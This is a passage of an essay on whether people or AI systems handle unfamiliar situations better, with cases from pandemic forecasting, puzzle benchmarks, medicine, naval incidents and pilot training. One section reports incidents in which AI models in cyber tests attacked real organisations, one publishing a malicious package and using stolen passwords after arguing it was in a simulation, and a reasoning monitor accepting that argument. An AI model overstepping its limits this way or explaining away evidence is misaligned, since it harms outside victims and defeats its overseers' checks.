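COVID-19 was still new in April 2020, when Gabriel Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public. Respondents made four predictions about the pandemic's size by the end of the year, each with a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Well-judged ranges would have contained three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, and the public's contained fewer. Most of the experts' misses were underestimates.

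So expertise helped, but the experts did not recognise how far the situation lay outside what they knew. This is what we would expect if people's confidence depends on how coherent their explanation is. Epidemiologists had good models of how an infection spreads, but had never seen how whole countries behave during a pandemic like this one.

Over the following winter, Nikos Bosse and colleagues (2022) compared the combined forecast of researchers and volunteers with that of a group of epidemiological and statistical models. Both predicted weekly cases and deaths in Germany and Poland up to four weeks ahead. Forecasts received a larger penalty the further they were from the truth and the vaguer they were. Two weeks ahead, people's penalty was 11% lower than the models' for cases but 26% higher for deaths.

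Deaths follow cases after a few weeks in a fairly stable proportion, which gave models a regular relation to use. The number of cases depended more on events such as a government's decision to close schools, which people could read about in the newspaper before it affected any figures. People may have done better on cases because they could anticipate these "broken legs", meaning exceptional events that the models' data didn't yet reflect. By that time everyone also had several months of data, so the disease was no longer entirely new.

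The models in this study were not current AI systems, which can also use news reports. The results do suggest that a situation can be new in some respects and familiar in others, and that people and machines may each be better at handling part of it.

### Tests that turned out to be real

In 2026 several AI models mistook, or claimed to mistake, the real internet for a simulation. Anthropic regularly tests whether its Claude models can carry out cyberattacks. In these exercises the model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and find hidden text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models then broke into the systems of three real organisations.

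One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public library that programmers use worldwide. It needed an email address to open an account there, and to get the address it first tried to obtain a phone number and the money to pay for that number. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database.

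Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. An internal research model decided that the internet it had found was a complete replica, then realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the run, the model usually continued the attack.

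Anthropic's first account, in July, attributed all this mainly to the false information in the instructions. By September, after studying the records more closely, Anthropic had found two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued the task even when it could do harm. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real did little to change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence became unmistakable. This suggests that failing to recognise the situation was only part of the problem. Anthropic is judging its own product, and has asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate as well.

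People took a long time to notice the incidents. The earliest known one happened in January but came to light only in August. The first three that Anthropic reported happened in April or later. Anthropic found them on 24 July, a day after it began a review in response to OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident on 21 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first had noticed nothing, though PyPI's automatic security system did remove the package.

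The delay mainly shows that nobody was looking. Anthropic says that live monitoring or a more thorough reading of the records would have revealed the problem sooner. It also thinks that a human doing the exercise would probably have realised the situation was real because of the lengths required to publish the package. The situation would have been ordinary for that person, but it was new to the people running the tests, who did not know the connection was open and had never tried an exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

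Once people did look, they partly adopted the model's explanation. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. An automatic monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have made the same mistake, because it also accepted Mythos 5's argument for a simulation. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to see signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them the individual results without the preceding story. Similarly, in nuclear plants and steel mills, a newcomer often spotted the problem that the operators had explained away. Somebody checking an AI's work may also do better to look at the raw evidence before reading the AI's account of it.

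According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where the UK's AI Security Institute had given it internet access deliberately rather than by mistake.

### Questions designed to trip a model

Questions that require flexible thinking can test the general claim that people handle novelty and AI does not. In 2025, Jonathan Kim and colleagues used 100 such medical questions, modelled on the Einstellung effect, the tendency of a familiar solution to block a better one. Each looked like a standard exam question but contained a detail that made the standard answer wrong. Doctors got about two thirds right, while most of the language models got less than half. The models were often confident in their wrong answers.

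This is evidence of a weakness in the models, but it can't show that doctors are more flexible in general, because the researchers wrote the questions to exploit that weakness. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right on 70% of all questions and their errors are independent. On a test made up only of questions the model gets wrong, the model scores 0% and the doctor still scores 70%. A test made up only of questions the doctor gets wrong would give the opposite result. A test built around the model's errors is more useful for estimating how often a doctor could correct the model, provided that the trick questions resemble the cases the model gets wrong in practice.

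The models in that study are also old. *MedEinst* (2026) examined later ones, including GPT-5, on cases where a decisive detail contradicts the typical diagnosis, and found three kinds of failure. Sometimes the model's reasoning never mentioned the detail, and sometimes it mentioned the detail but settled on the most likely disease without testing it. More advanced models also invented a mechanism to make the detail fit the wrong diagnosis. Trainee anaesthetists dealing with a blocked breathing tube made some similar mistakes, so an organisation can't assume that people will avoid them.

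### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system handles tasks unlike any it has seen. The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games with no instructions. Players must work out the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. The Decoder reported at the launch that every leading AI model scored below 1%, while ordinary people could solve the games.

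Within the year, AI scores rose so much that this no longer looked like strong support for the claim that people handle novelty and AI does not. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

Part of the improvement came from letting models remember more. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself, while the other set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which reports the foundation's results of 4 December.

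| Model | Standard set-up | With its reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The second column seems the fairer comparison with people, because a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also struggle. But the first column is useful in practice because it shows that the same model can handle unfamiliar situations in one product and fail in another, depending on the software around it.

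The claim that people can solve every game means only that some of those tested solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game in which only two of 12 people finished all the levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median excludes everyone who failed the level. The exact figures may have shifted, because ARC Prize revised five of its measures after the launch, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

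Developers may have trained their models on similar games after March, which would make the test less novel. The games are also kind environments in Hogarth's sense. Their rules never change, every action has an immediate and visible result, and a wrong move does no harm. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world. A model that can learn a game by trying things out may still fail in a hospital, where it can't experiment on patients and might not learn for weeks that it was wrong.

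### Problems that nobody had solved

AI systems also proved several famous mathematical conjectures in 2026. By the time GPT-5.6 scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3, it had already settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about covering the lines of a network with closed loops so that each line is used exactly twice. OpenAI wrote that it was puzzled by the low score. Later that year, an OpenAI system solved a version of the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers.

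A case is off-distribution when it differs from what a system learned from, and these problems may not have differed much, even though nobody had solved them before. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, uses concepts that appear in thousands of textbooks and papers. The rules of proof are the same for an open problem as for a student exercise, and a system can check each step as it goes. People may have failed to solve these problems because the search was too long or because it required knowing too many separate fields. Some of the proofs may also contain new kinds of ideas, which would be better evidence that AI can cope with novelty. ARC Prize plans to test for that directly in 2027, with tasks that require inventing something.

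The difference between a hard problem and an off-distribution one matters when deciding where people should stay in charge. A hard problem with stable rules and checkable answers is a poor place to keep a person in charge, even if it has long resisted human experts. Reading a routine blood test is a well-understood task, but it becomes off-distribution when the laboratory changes its method without telling anyone.

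## Applying the conditions to decisions in war

In war, opponents change their methods on purpose and try to hide the changes, whereas a laboratory that changes its method without telling nurses does not mean to mislead them. Armed forces therefore have even more reason than hospitals to want people who can cope with situations that a system's training did not cover. We can judge whether experienced officers can do this in the same way as for nurses and fire captains, by asking whether their environment contains valid cues and whether they have had a proper chance to learn them.

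Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker. They think war provides the cues that intuition depends on, and that the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. For instance, an army that cuts its enemy's supply lines may still lose, but it has probably improved its chances.

In War Room's *Meat Versus Machines* (2024), Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, are much more doubtful about officers' intuition. They think US policy keeps people in control of lethal decisions largely because of a belief that human intuition is superior, which they say the facts don't justify. They set aside the idea that people have some spiritual access to the truth, because nobody can test it. They also give little weight to gut feelings that evolved for our ancestors' very different world. That leaves expert intuition, which needs a predictable environment, repeated practice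 and quick, clear feedback.

Hill and Gerras argue that wars seldom offer the conditions under which expert intuition can be trusted. Realistic training helps, but it differs from war. Officers get more practice in a long war, but circumstances keep changing, and the results of a decision may be delayed or unclear. Officers who make the worst decisions may not survive to learn from them. Hill and Gerras also quote Kahneman's observation that leaders are especially likely to fall back on intuition when they are very uncertain. If so, officers rely on intuition most when they have the least reason to trust it.

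These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Kahneman and Klein's claim is about the environment, while Hill and Gerras mostly describe the chance to learn it. War could contain plenty of valid cues that hardly anyone gets to learn. In the lens equation, Re would then be high and G low, and an officer would do badly even though someone with the right experience could predict events. Some disagreement remains, because Hill and Gerras also say that war is seldom predictable. Neither pair gives data that would settle it.

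Hill and Gerras suggest that a military AI could learn where officers can't, because it can survive its mistakes. But to learn from a mistake, it also needs data showing that it made one. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, warns that data about combat are scarce, and that deception and the placement of sensors skew the data that exist.

### Tasks that recur and tasks that do not

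Officers are probably not equally good at every part of their job, since few other professionals are. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions of what people will do, which lack accurate models and direct observations. Applying both conditions to particular tasks gives a rough ordering of how far intuition can be trusted in each.

| Judgment | Are there valid cues? | Can people learn them? |
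|---|---|---|
| Where a missile will land | Yes, from the laws of motion | It hardly matters, because a computer can calculate the answer |
| What a vehicle or radar track is | Usually, such as shape, speed, height and signals | Largely, from many known examples in peacetime |
| Whether an enemy unit is about to attack | Some, until the enemy hides or fakes them | Partly, in a long war |
| What a government intends in a first crisis with it | Unclear | Hardly, because there are few cases and the truth may never come out |

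A radar operator can watch thousands of tracks and find out what most of them were, but a leader in a first crisis with another government has no earlier crises with it to learn from. If the leader stands firm and the other government backs down, the leader may still not know whether it ever meant to attack.

Expert intuition is therefore most likely to be found in the recurring tasks, but an AI system is also likely to have the most examples of those tasks. Both the person and the system are short of examples of the other tasks.

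People who defend human control often appeal to those other tasks. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that commanders' intuition will matter more as AI spreads, because war is novel and uncertain. The OODA loop is the strategist John Boyd's description of decision-making as observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd thought that orientation, which includes a person's culture and past experience, shapes the other steps. The article also warns that AI predictions get worse where data are sparse, as with nuclear war.

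If situations in war really never repeated, however, an expert would have nothing to recognise. No living officer has fought a nuclear war, for example. Officers can still reason about one from what they know of history and politics, which may be better than nothing, but that is not expert intuition. Language models have also been trained on much of the same history.

Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, who run a consultancy on decision support, argue in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, that AI in a novel situation tends to freeze or carry on regardless, while experienced people adapt. Their main example, the fall of Mosul in 2014, doesn't show this. The US military command for the Middle East expected Iraqi forces to hold the city against a few thousand ISIS fighters, but the Iraqi army's troop numbers included "ghost soldiers", who gave up half their pay in return for not turning up.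 Solly and Tarshish are surely right that an AI system given those numbers would have been wrong, but so were the experienced officers who had them. Someone who had recently visited the Iraqi units might have done better, because they would have had different information.

### The case for trained judgment

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) defends human judgment in much more detail. It focuses on opaque systems, whose users and developers can't see how a given input leads to a given output. It starts from virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle in which a person of good character sees what a situation calls for without having to work it out from rules.

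Wood and Rebera argue that practical rules generally have exceptions, and that recognising one can't always be a matter of applying a further rule. They therefore think that good judgment is uncodifiable, meaning that nobody could write it down as a set of instructions. If anyone could, they say, engineers would probably have built it into the systems already. Their example is an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A targeting system may correctly identify him as someone the law allows it to attack, but miss what would make many soldiers hesitate. People can be stopped by something that matters even when they aren't looking for it.

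They then argue that people can apply this judgment to the AI systems themselves. An animal handler can't see into an animal's brain, but learns from small signs what the animal is doing and is likely to do next. Similarly, an operator could get to know an AI system and learn the signs that it is nearing the limits of what it can do.

Wood and Rebera also treat judgment as a resource that runs out and has to be replenished. In their view, a commander should hand a task to an opaque system only if she expects that she would otherwise run out of judgment before making all the important decisions. Suppose an adversary is massing forces near the border, and the commander can handle the present threats but not a second front. If that front opened, she might let a system intercept incoming missiles by itself and make the other decisions herself.

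Wood and Rebera accept that commanders get tired, often know little about the technology and are prone to automation bias. A superior should take decisions about opaque systems away from an officer who lacks the judgment to make them. Wood and Rebera see good character as one layer of protection, to be combined with technical safeguards and rules.

The argument about codifying judgment works best against programs that follow written instructions. A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples, as people do, so an expert's inability to state a skill doesn't show that a machine can't acquire it. But the machine needs suitable examples, and there may not be many in war.

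The comparison with an animal handler looks stronger, at least for an operator whose work meets the two conditions. A handler may spend years with one animal, which behaves fairly consistently and reacts at once. An operator who used the same program every day on targets whose identity later became known could similarly learn how it tends to behave. But Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, after which the operator's knowledge may be out of date. In combat, the operator may also never learn whether the system identified a target correctly. A program's wrong answer can also look just like a right one, whereas a dog usually shows that it is frightened.

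The idea of managing one's judgment has a different problem, since the commander has to assess her own mind, and Kahneman and Klein found little reason to think people are good at that. Wood and Rebera propose as a check that a commander who has delegated should finish the day with almost no judgment left, or else she delegated too early. But this would leave her little in reserve for a surprise. She might do better to set a limit in advance, like the surgeons who allow themselves five more minutes before switching to open surgery.

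Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to judgments that an outcome can later prove right or wrong. They do not apply to an officer's decision about whether to spare the bathing soldier, because no outcome will show whether it was right. A country might want a person to make that decision because a person can be held responsible for it, as Wood and Rebera also argue. This reason for human control does not depend on people being more accurate in unfamiliar situations.

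### USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's armed forces also used. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could reconstruct those minutes almost second by second because the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded radar data and the buttons the crew pressed.

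Shortly after the airliner took off, an operator picked up a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his equipment set to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds, so the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Word spread that the contact was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the timetable covered two time zones and the plane was 27 minutes late.

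When the plane was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending, but it never did. The crew's reports and recollections differed greatly from the recorded data.

| | Crew's reports and recollections | Aegis data |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Military | Civilian only |
| Height at 15 miles | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| Height and speed about a minute before launch | 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots | 12,000 feet and climbing, 380 knots |
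| Height at launch | 6,000 to 10,000 feet | 12,950 feet |

The plane did pass through 7,800 feet, but only 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. At least one crew member seems to have seen that figure as the wreck fell and later remembered it as coming earlier.

Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer was so sure the contact was an F-14 that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also thought he might have misread his display, or called out distances that others took for heights. Cox, who directs the Navy's history office, says instead that the captain asked about the contact using a track number that the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet, which was descending. The crew's answer was then correct, but about the wrong aircraft. Cox's explanation attributes much of the mistake to the computer's reuse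 of track numbers rather than to people's minds. On either account, the ship's own radar showed the airliner climbing.

The crew already had reasons to see an approaching aircraft as an Iranian attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, its fighters had flown during a sea battle in April, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. But the setting was much less familiar. This was one of the first times the Navy had used Aegis in battle, and it had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean. The crew had to use them close to a busy airport while manoeuvring violently in a gunfight. The captain, William Rogers, had less than four minutes between hearing of the threat and deciding to fire.

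Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because he noticed that the contact was not giving off the radar signals he expected. The lack of signals was consistent with an airliner, but an F-14 can also fly with its radar off, so he could explain it away.

Commander David Carlson, on the nearby USS Sides, saw much the same signs and correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. His ship's radar showed it climbing steadily, there were no signals typical of an F-14, and the aircraft didn't react when he aimed his missile radar at it. Cox writes that Carlson kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information.

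Nobody can be sure that better information would have changed the decision. General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe both reviewed the investigation. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it probably was not, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. The investigators found that Rogers had acted prudently on what he was told, but might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

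Aegis measured the airliner's height and code correctly and left people to work out what they meant. As Crowe pointed out in 1988, nobody had ever claimed that it could identify types of aircraft. People therefore did not overrule a correct identification by the machine, although *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified the airliner.

The aftermath shows how poor feedback in war can be. Twenty-five minutes after the missiles hit, Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14. More than nine hours later, its reports still described a descending aircraft with a military code. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted that the first public account from Washington also described the plane as diving and outside its air corridor. The truth came out because an airliner was missing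 and the ship had kept recordings. If the crew had destroyed a harmless aircraft that nobody missed, they might have gone on believing that they had recognised an attack. A program trained on the ship's reports would have learned the same mistake.

### HMS Gloucester

Early on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester detected a fast-moving contact leaving the coast 21 miles away. According to the Gazette, the British government's official journal, the operations room judged it to be a Silkworm anti-ship missile in less than a minute. Gloucester fired two missiles and destroyed it before it could reach the allied ships, which included an American battleship.

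The official account gives no reason for the crew's judgment, but Gary Klein looked into it for his book *Sources of Power* (1998). Michael Riley, the officer responsible for air defence, had believed the contact was a missile almost as soon as he saw it, but he couldn't properly explain why. American attack aircraft regularly flew back over the same coast, often with their identification equipment switched off, and on his radar they looked much like a Silkworm. Riley thought this contact had been accelerating, but the recordings showed that it had not.

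Klein's explanation is that the missile flew lower than the aircraft, so radar reflections from the land hid it for longer and it first appeared on the screen further out to sea than the aircraft usually did. A Silkworm attack was new, but Riley was very familiar with the normal aircraft traffic off that coast and apparently sensed that something was wrong with this radar contact.

This fits both conditions well. The cue came from the physics of radar, and Riley had seen many ordinary flights from the same direction. Like the neonatal nurses, he could notice that something was abnormal without being able to say what. But the explanation came afterwards, and it does not show how reliably he could have told missiles from aircraft on other days.

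Gloucester's crew also had reason to expect an attack, because the ships had come within ten miles of the coast. Vincennes's crew expected one too, and both ships fired soon after deciding that a contact was hostile. If Gloucester had destroyed an American aircraft, investigators would probably have concluded that Riley saw a missile because he expected an attack.

### Stanislav Petrov

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a missile-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. The usual explanation is that the system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of missile engines.

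In a 1999 interview with the *Washington Post*, Petrov described "a funny feeling in my gut", but he also gave reasons. He had learned to expect that a nuclear attack would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Ground radar showed no missiles, although it could not have detected them until some minutes after the satellites did. In other interviews he said he distrusted the system because it was new and unfinished.

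The part he knew best was the warning system, which he had worked on as an engineer. Among the three incidents, this is perhaps the best support for Wood and Rebera's idea that people can use their judgment to assess a machine. But his belief about how an attack would begin could not have come from experience, because nobody had ever seen a nuclear war start. It might also have been wrong, since a small first strike aimed at Soviet commanders was at least conceivable. He seems to have relied on an argument about American intentions as much as on recognising a pattern.

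A made-up calculation shows why his success says little about how good his judgment was. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, that the system would certainly have detected one, and that it raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance that the attack was real would be

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

An officer who ignored the screen and called every alarm false would be right 99% of the time. The officer's record so far would be perfect, because every warning of a nuclear attack has been false, but the officer would be wrong the first time a warning was true. Officers can only learn from these alarms to dismiss them, which makes this a wicked environment for learning to recognise an attack. Petrov may well have judged the evidence well, but the outcome would have been the same if he had refused to believe that nuclear war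 could happen.

### What single successes leave out

People retell the stories of Riley and Petrov because both men were right and the stakes were enormous. They rarely tell stories about officers who felt strongly that something was wrong, checked and found nothing. In the Flemish study of sick children, doctors' hunches about apparently healthy children were right twice and wrong 44 times. Someone who collected only the memorable cases would have recorded the two correct hunches and missed the false alarms.

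Luck is also hard to rule out when each officer makes only a few such decisions. If 100 officers each judged five contacts by tossing a coin, about three would get all five right. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance are prone to an illusion of skill, and they mention business books that celebrate leaders whose gut decisions owed more to luck than to genius. An armed force that promoted people for five correct decisions could easily mistake luck for skill too.

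Failures can mislead in the same way. Carlson correctly identified the aircraft that the Vincennes crew got wrong, so the case does not show that naval officers are generally bad at identifying aircraft. Measuring how good they are would require a count of their false alarms, missed threats and correct identifications, which is hardly ever available in war.

### Cadets, the public and advice from a machine

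Experiments can provide one, at least for simple tasks. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, tested in 2022. The public sample included only people aged 25 or under who had been to university, to make the two groups more similar.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by looking at the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some of the features were obscured. In most rounds they then received advice, said to come from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were told whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The advice was wrong about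 half the time.

The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could have checked the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

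The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to adopt the AI's mistakes. They were nearly twice as willing to change their answer when the adviser had been extensively tested, but testing made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and training in AI may explain their better judgment, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets all attended one American academy and took the test after ChatGPT had made AI much more familiar.

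They were also better at the task. In the practice rounds, the public's accuracy was close to that of guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject good advice from a machine. But this result may largely reflect how the rounds were counted. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, close to the 524 or so expected if every easier round with AI advice were included (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four ninths of them). The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. In those rounds, a cadet who didn't switch had accepted the advice.

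The finding about wrong advice is still useful, because the cadets might one day have to check a targeting system. But identifying an aircraft from a guide is a recurring task with stable cues, and the cadets had all the information they needed. The experiment did not test whether they would notice something the guide left out, or whether they would act when a system failed to raise an alarm.

Military AI also gives people fewer chances to notice an odd detail, however good their judgment is, because fewer people do the work and they have less time. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines data to help find targets, needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. They add that the United States reportedly used Maven extensively in its 2026 war with Iran, where information reached senior commanders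 in minutes instead of hours or days.

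## Training and testing people for cases they have not met

People who work with a system like Maven also get less practice at judging cases for themselves. Exercises can replace some of that practice, but it is less obvious that they make people better at handling cases the exercises did not anticipate. Some of the best evidence comes from airline pilots, who rehearse emergencies throughout their careers.

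### Emergencies that pilots had rehearsed

Pilots usually know before a training session which emergencies they will face, so they practise responding to emergencies much more than recognising them. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how this affects pilots' skills in an experiment published in 2013 and described in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). They gave 18 airline pilots three standard emergencies in a simulator, including an engine failure during take-off. When the emergencies came as they usually do in training, the pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way. Their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

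Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) measured the effect in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty pilots practised recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high for the airspeed. Each then met the same stall twice, once after a warning and once as a surprise. To create the surprise, the researchers told the pilots that a new part of the experiment had begun and, just as the stall started, asked them to rate how sick they felt. The last column of the table gives the effect size d, a difference measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

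| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when warned | Pilots who did it when surprised | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
| Kept the nose down enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

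Pushing the nose down ends a stall, and most of the pilots who failed to do this first when surprised had done it correctly when they expected the stall. They all recovered safely in the end. The practice had been short, and Landman and colleagues acknowledge that fully trained pilots might cope better with surprise. Still, an organisation that tests its supervisors only in announced exercises will probably overestimate how well they will do at work.

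### Practice that varies

The same group tested a different kind of practice on another 20 airline pilots, using a simulated light aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Everyone practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each exercise several times. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the failures, varied the timing and the wind, and explained each fault only after the first attempt. These pilots took longer to identify the faults during practice, so a trainer who judged the courses by performance during practice might have chosen the wrong one.

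In the main test, one engine lost power and then the rudder almost stopped working. The pilots had practised each failure separately but had never practised landing with them. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Of the ten others, two landed on the runway and four lost control in the air. The test came soon after the practice, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts.

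The researchers also gave both groups a faulty speed indicator, a problem unrelated to engines or rudders. The pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice had apparently taught the pilots how an aircraft behaves when its engines pull unevenly, and they could apply this to a new situation. It had not made them noticeably better at handling surprises in general. For a nurse moving to newborn care, the equivalent would be varied cases that show how infection affects the body at different ages, rather than a general course in handling surprises.

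### Making rare problems less rare

People tend to miss rare problems, and an employer can counter this by adding artificial ones to the real work. For example, airport software adds pictures of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted each one.

In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting volunteers to report rare targets more readily, and most failed. They succeeded by occasionally interrupting the search with a short burst in which targets were common and the volunteers learned at once whether they were right. The volunteers then remained more willing to report targets during the long stretches when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

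A lower threshold also produces more false alarms. Suppose a supervisor with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 checks 10,000 answers from an AI system, 50 of which are wrong. If bursts of practice reduce the miss rate from 30% to 12%, the supervisor catches 44 errors instead of 35. But false alarms rise from about 700 to about 2,040, or nearly 150 more for each extra error caught. This trade is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least 150 times as bad as rechecking a correct answer.

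Artificial cases can also be used to test supervisors, which may be more valuable. The employer knows which cases are artificial, so it can count how many the supervisor misses, which is often impossible with real errors. But the count covers only the kinds of error the employer inserted, and a screener gets no practice at finding a weapon that isn't in the software's library.

### Learning from experts' reasons

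Artificial cases give people practice but no explanation of what to look for. ShadowBox, a training method from Gary Klein's company of the same name, tries to supply that explanation. A learner reads a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, the learner ranks the options and writes down why, then sees how a small panel of experts ranked them and why. Finally, the learner writes down what they learned from the comparison. The method's designers say that learners are eager to match the experts' rankings but learn most from the experts' reasons, which show what the experts noticed.

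This is plausible, because the lens studies found that people learned more from information about cues than from being told how each case turned out. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, tested the method and found that it brought trainees' rankings closer to the experts'. Klein and Borders both work for the company. Agreement with experts is also a limited measure, because it is only as good as the experts' judgment. If the panel's experience doesn't cover a case, the learner may pick up the panel's mistake. A more demanding test would use scenarios from an unfamiliar setting and compare the trainees' answers with what happened.

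### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem, another of Klein's methods, is used to find weaknesses in a plan rather than to train people. Before starting, the team imagines that the plan has failed badly, and each member writes down why. The team then pools the reasons and changes the plan. This makes it easier for people who might not want to criticise a colleague's plan to do so, because everyone has been asked to explain a failure.

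The evidence is mostly about confidence. In *The premortem*, Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. After the students thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were too confident in the plan to begin with, and these results don't show whether they were.

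A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington examined the length and type of people's explanations, not whether they were correct. Yet advocates also often cite it to say that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

A premortem takes little effort, however, and an organisation could hold one before it appoints a supervisor. The team would imagine that a year from now the AI makes a serious error and the supervisor approves it, and write down why. If several people write that the supervisor saw the AI's answer first, or had 200 other cases to check that day, the organisation can change those things in advance.

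### What the designers did not imagine

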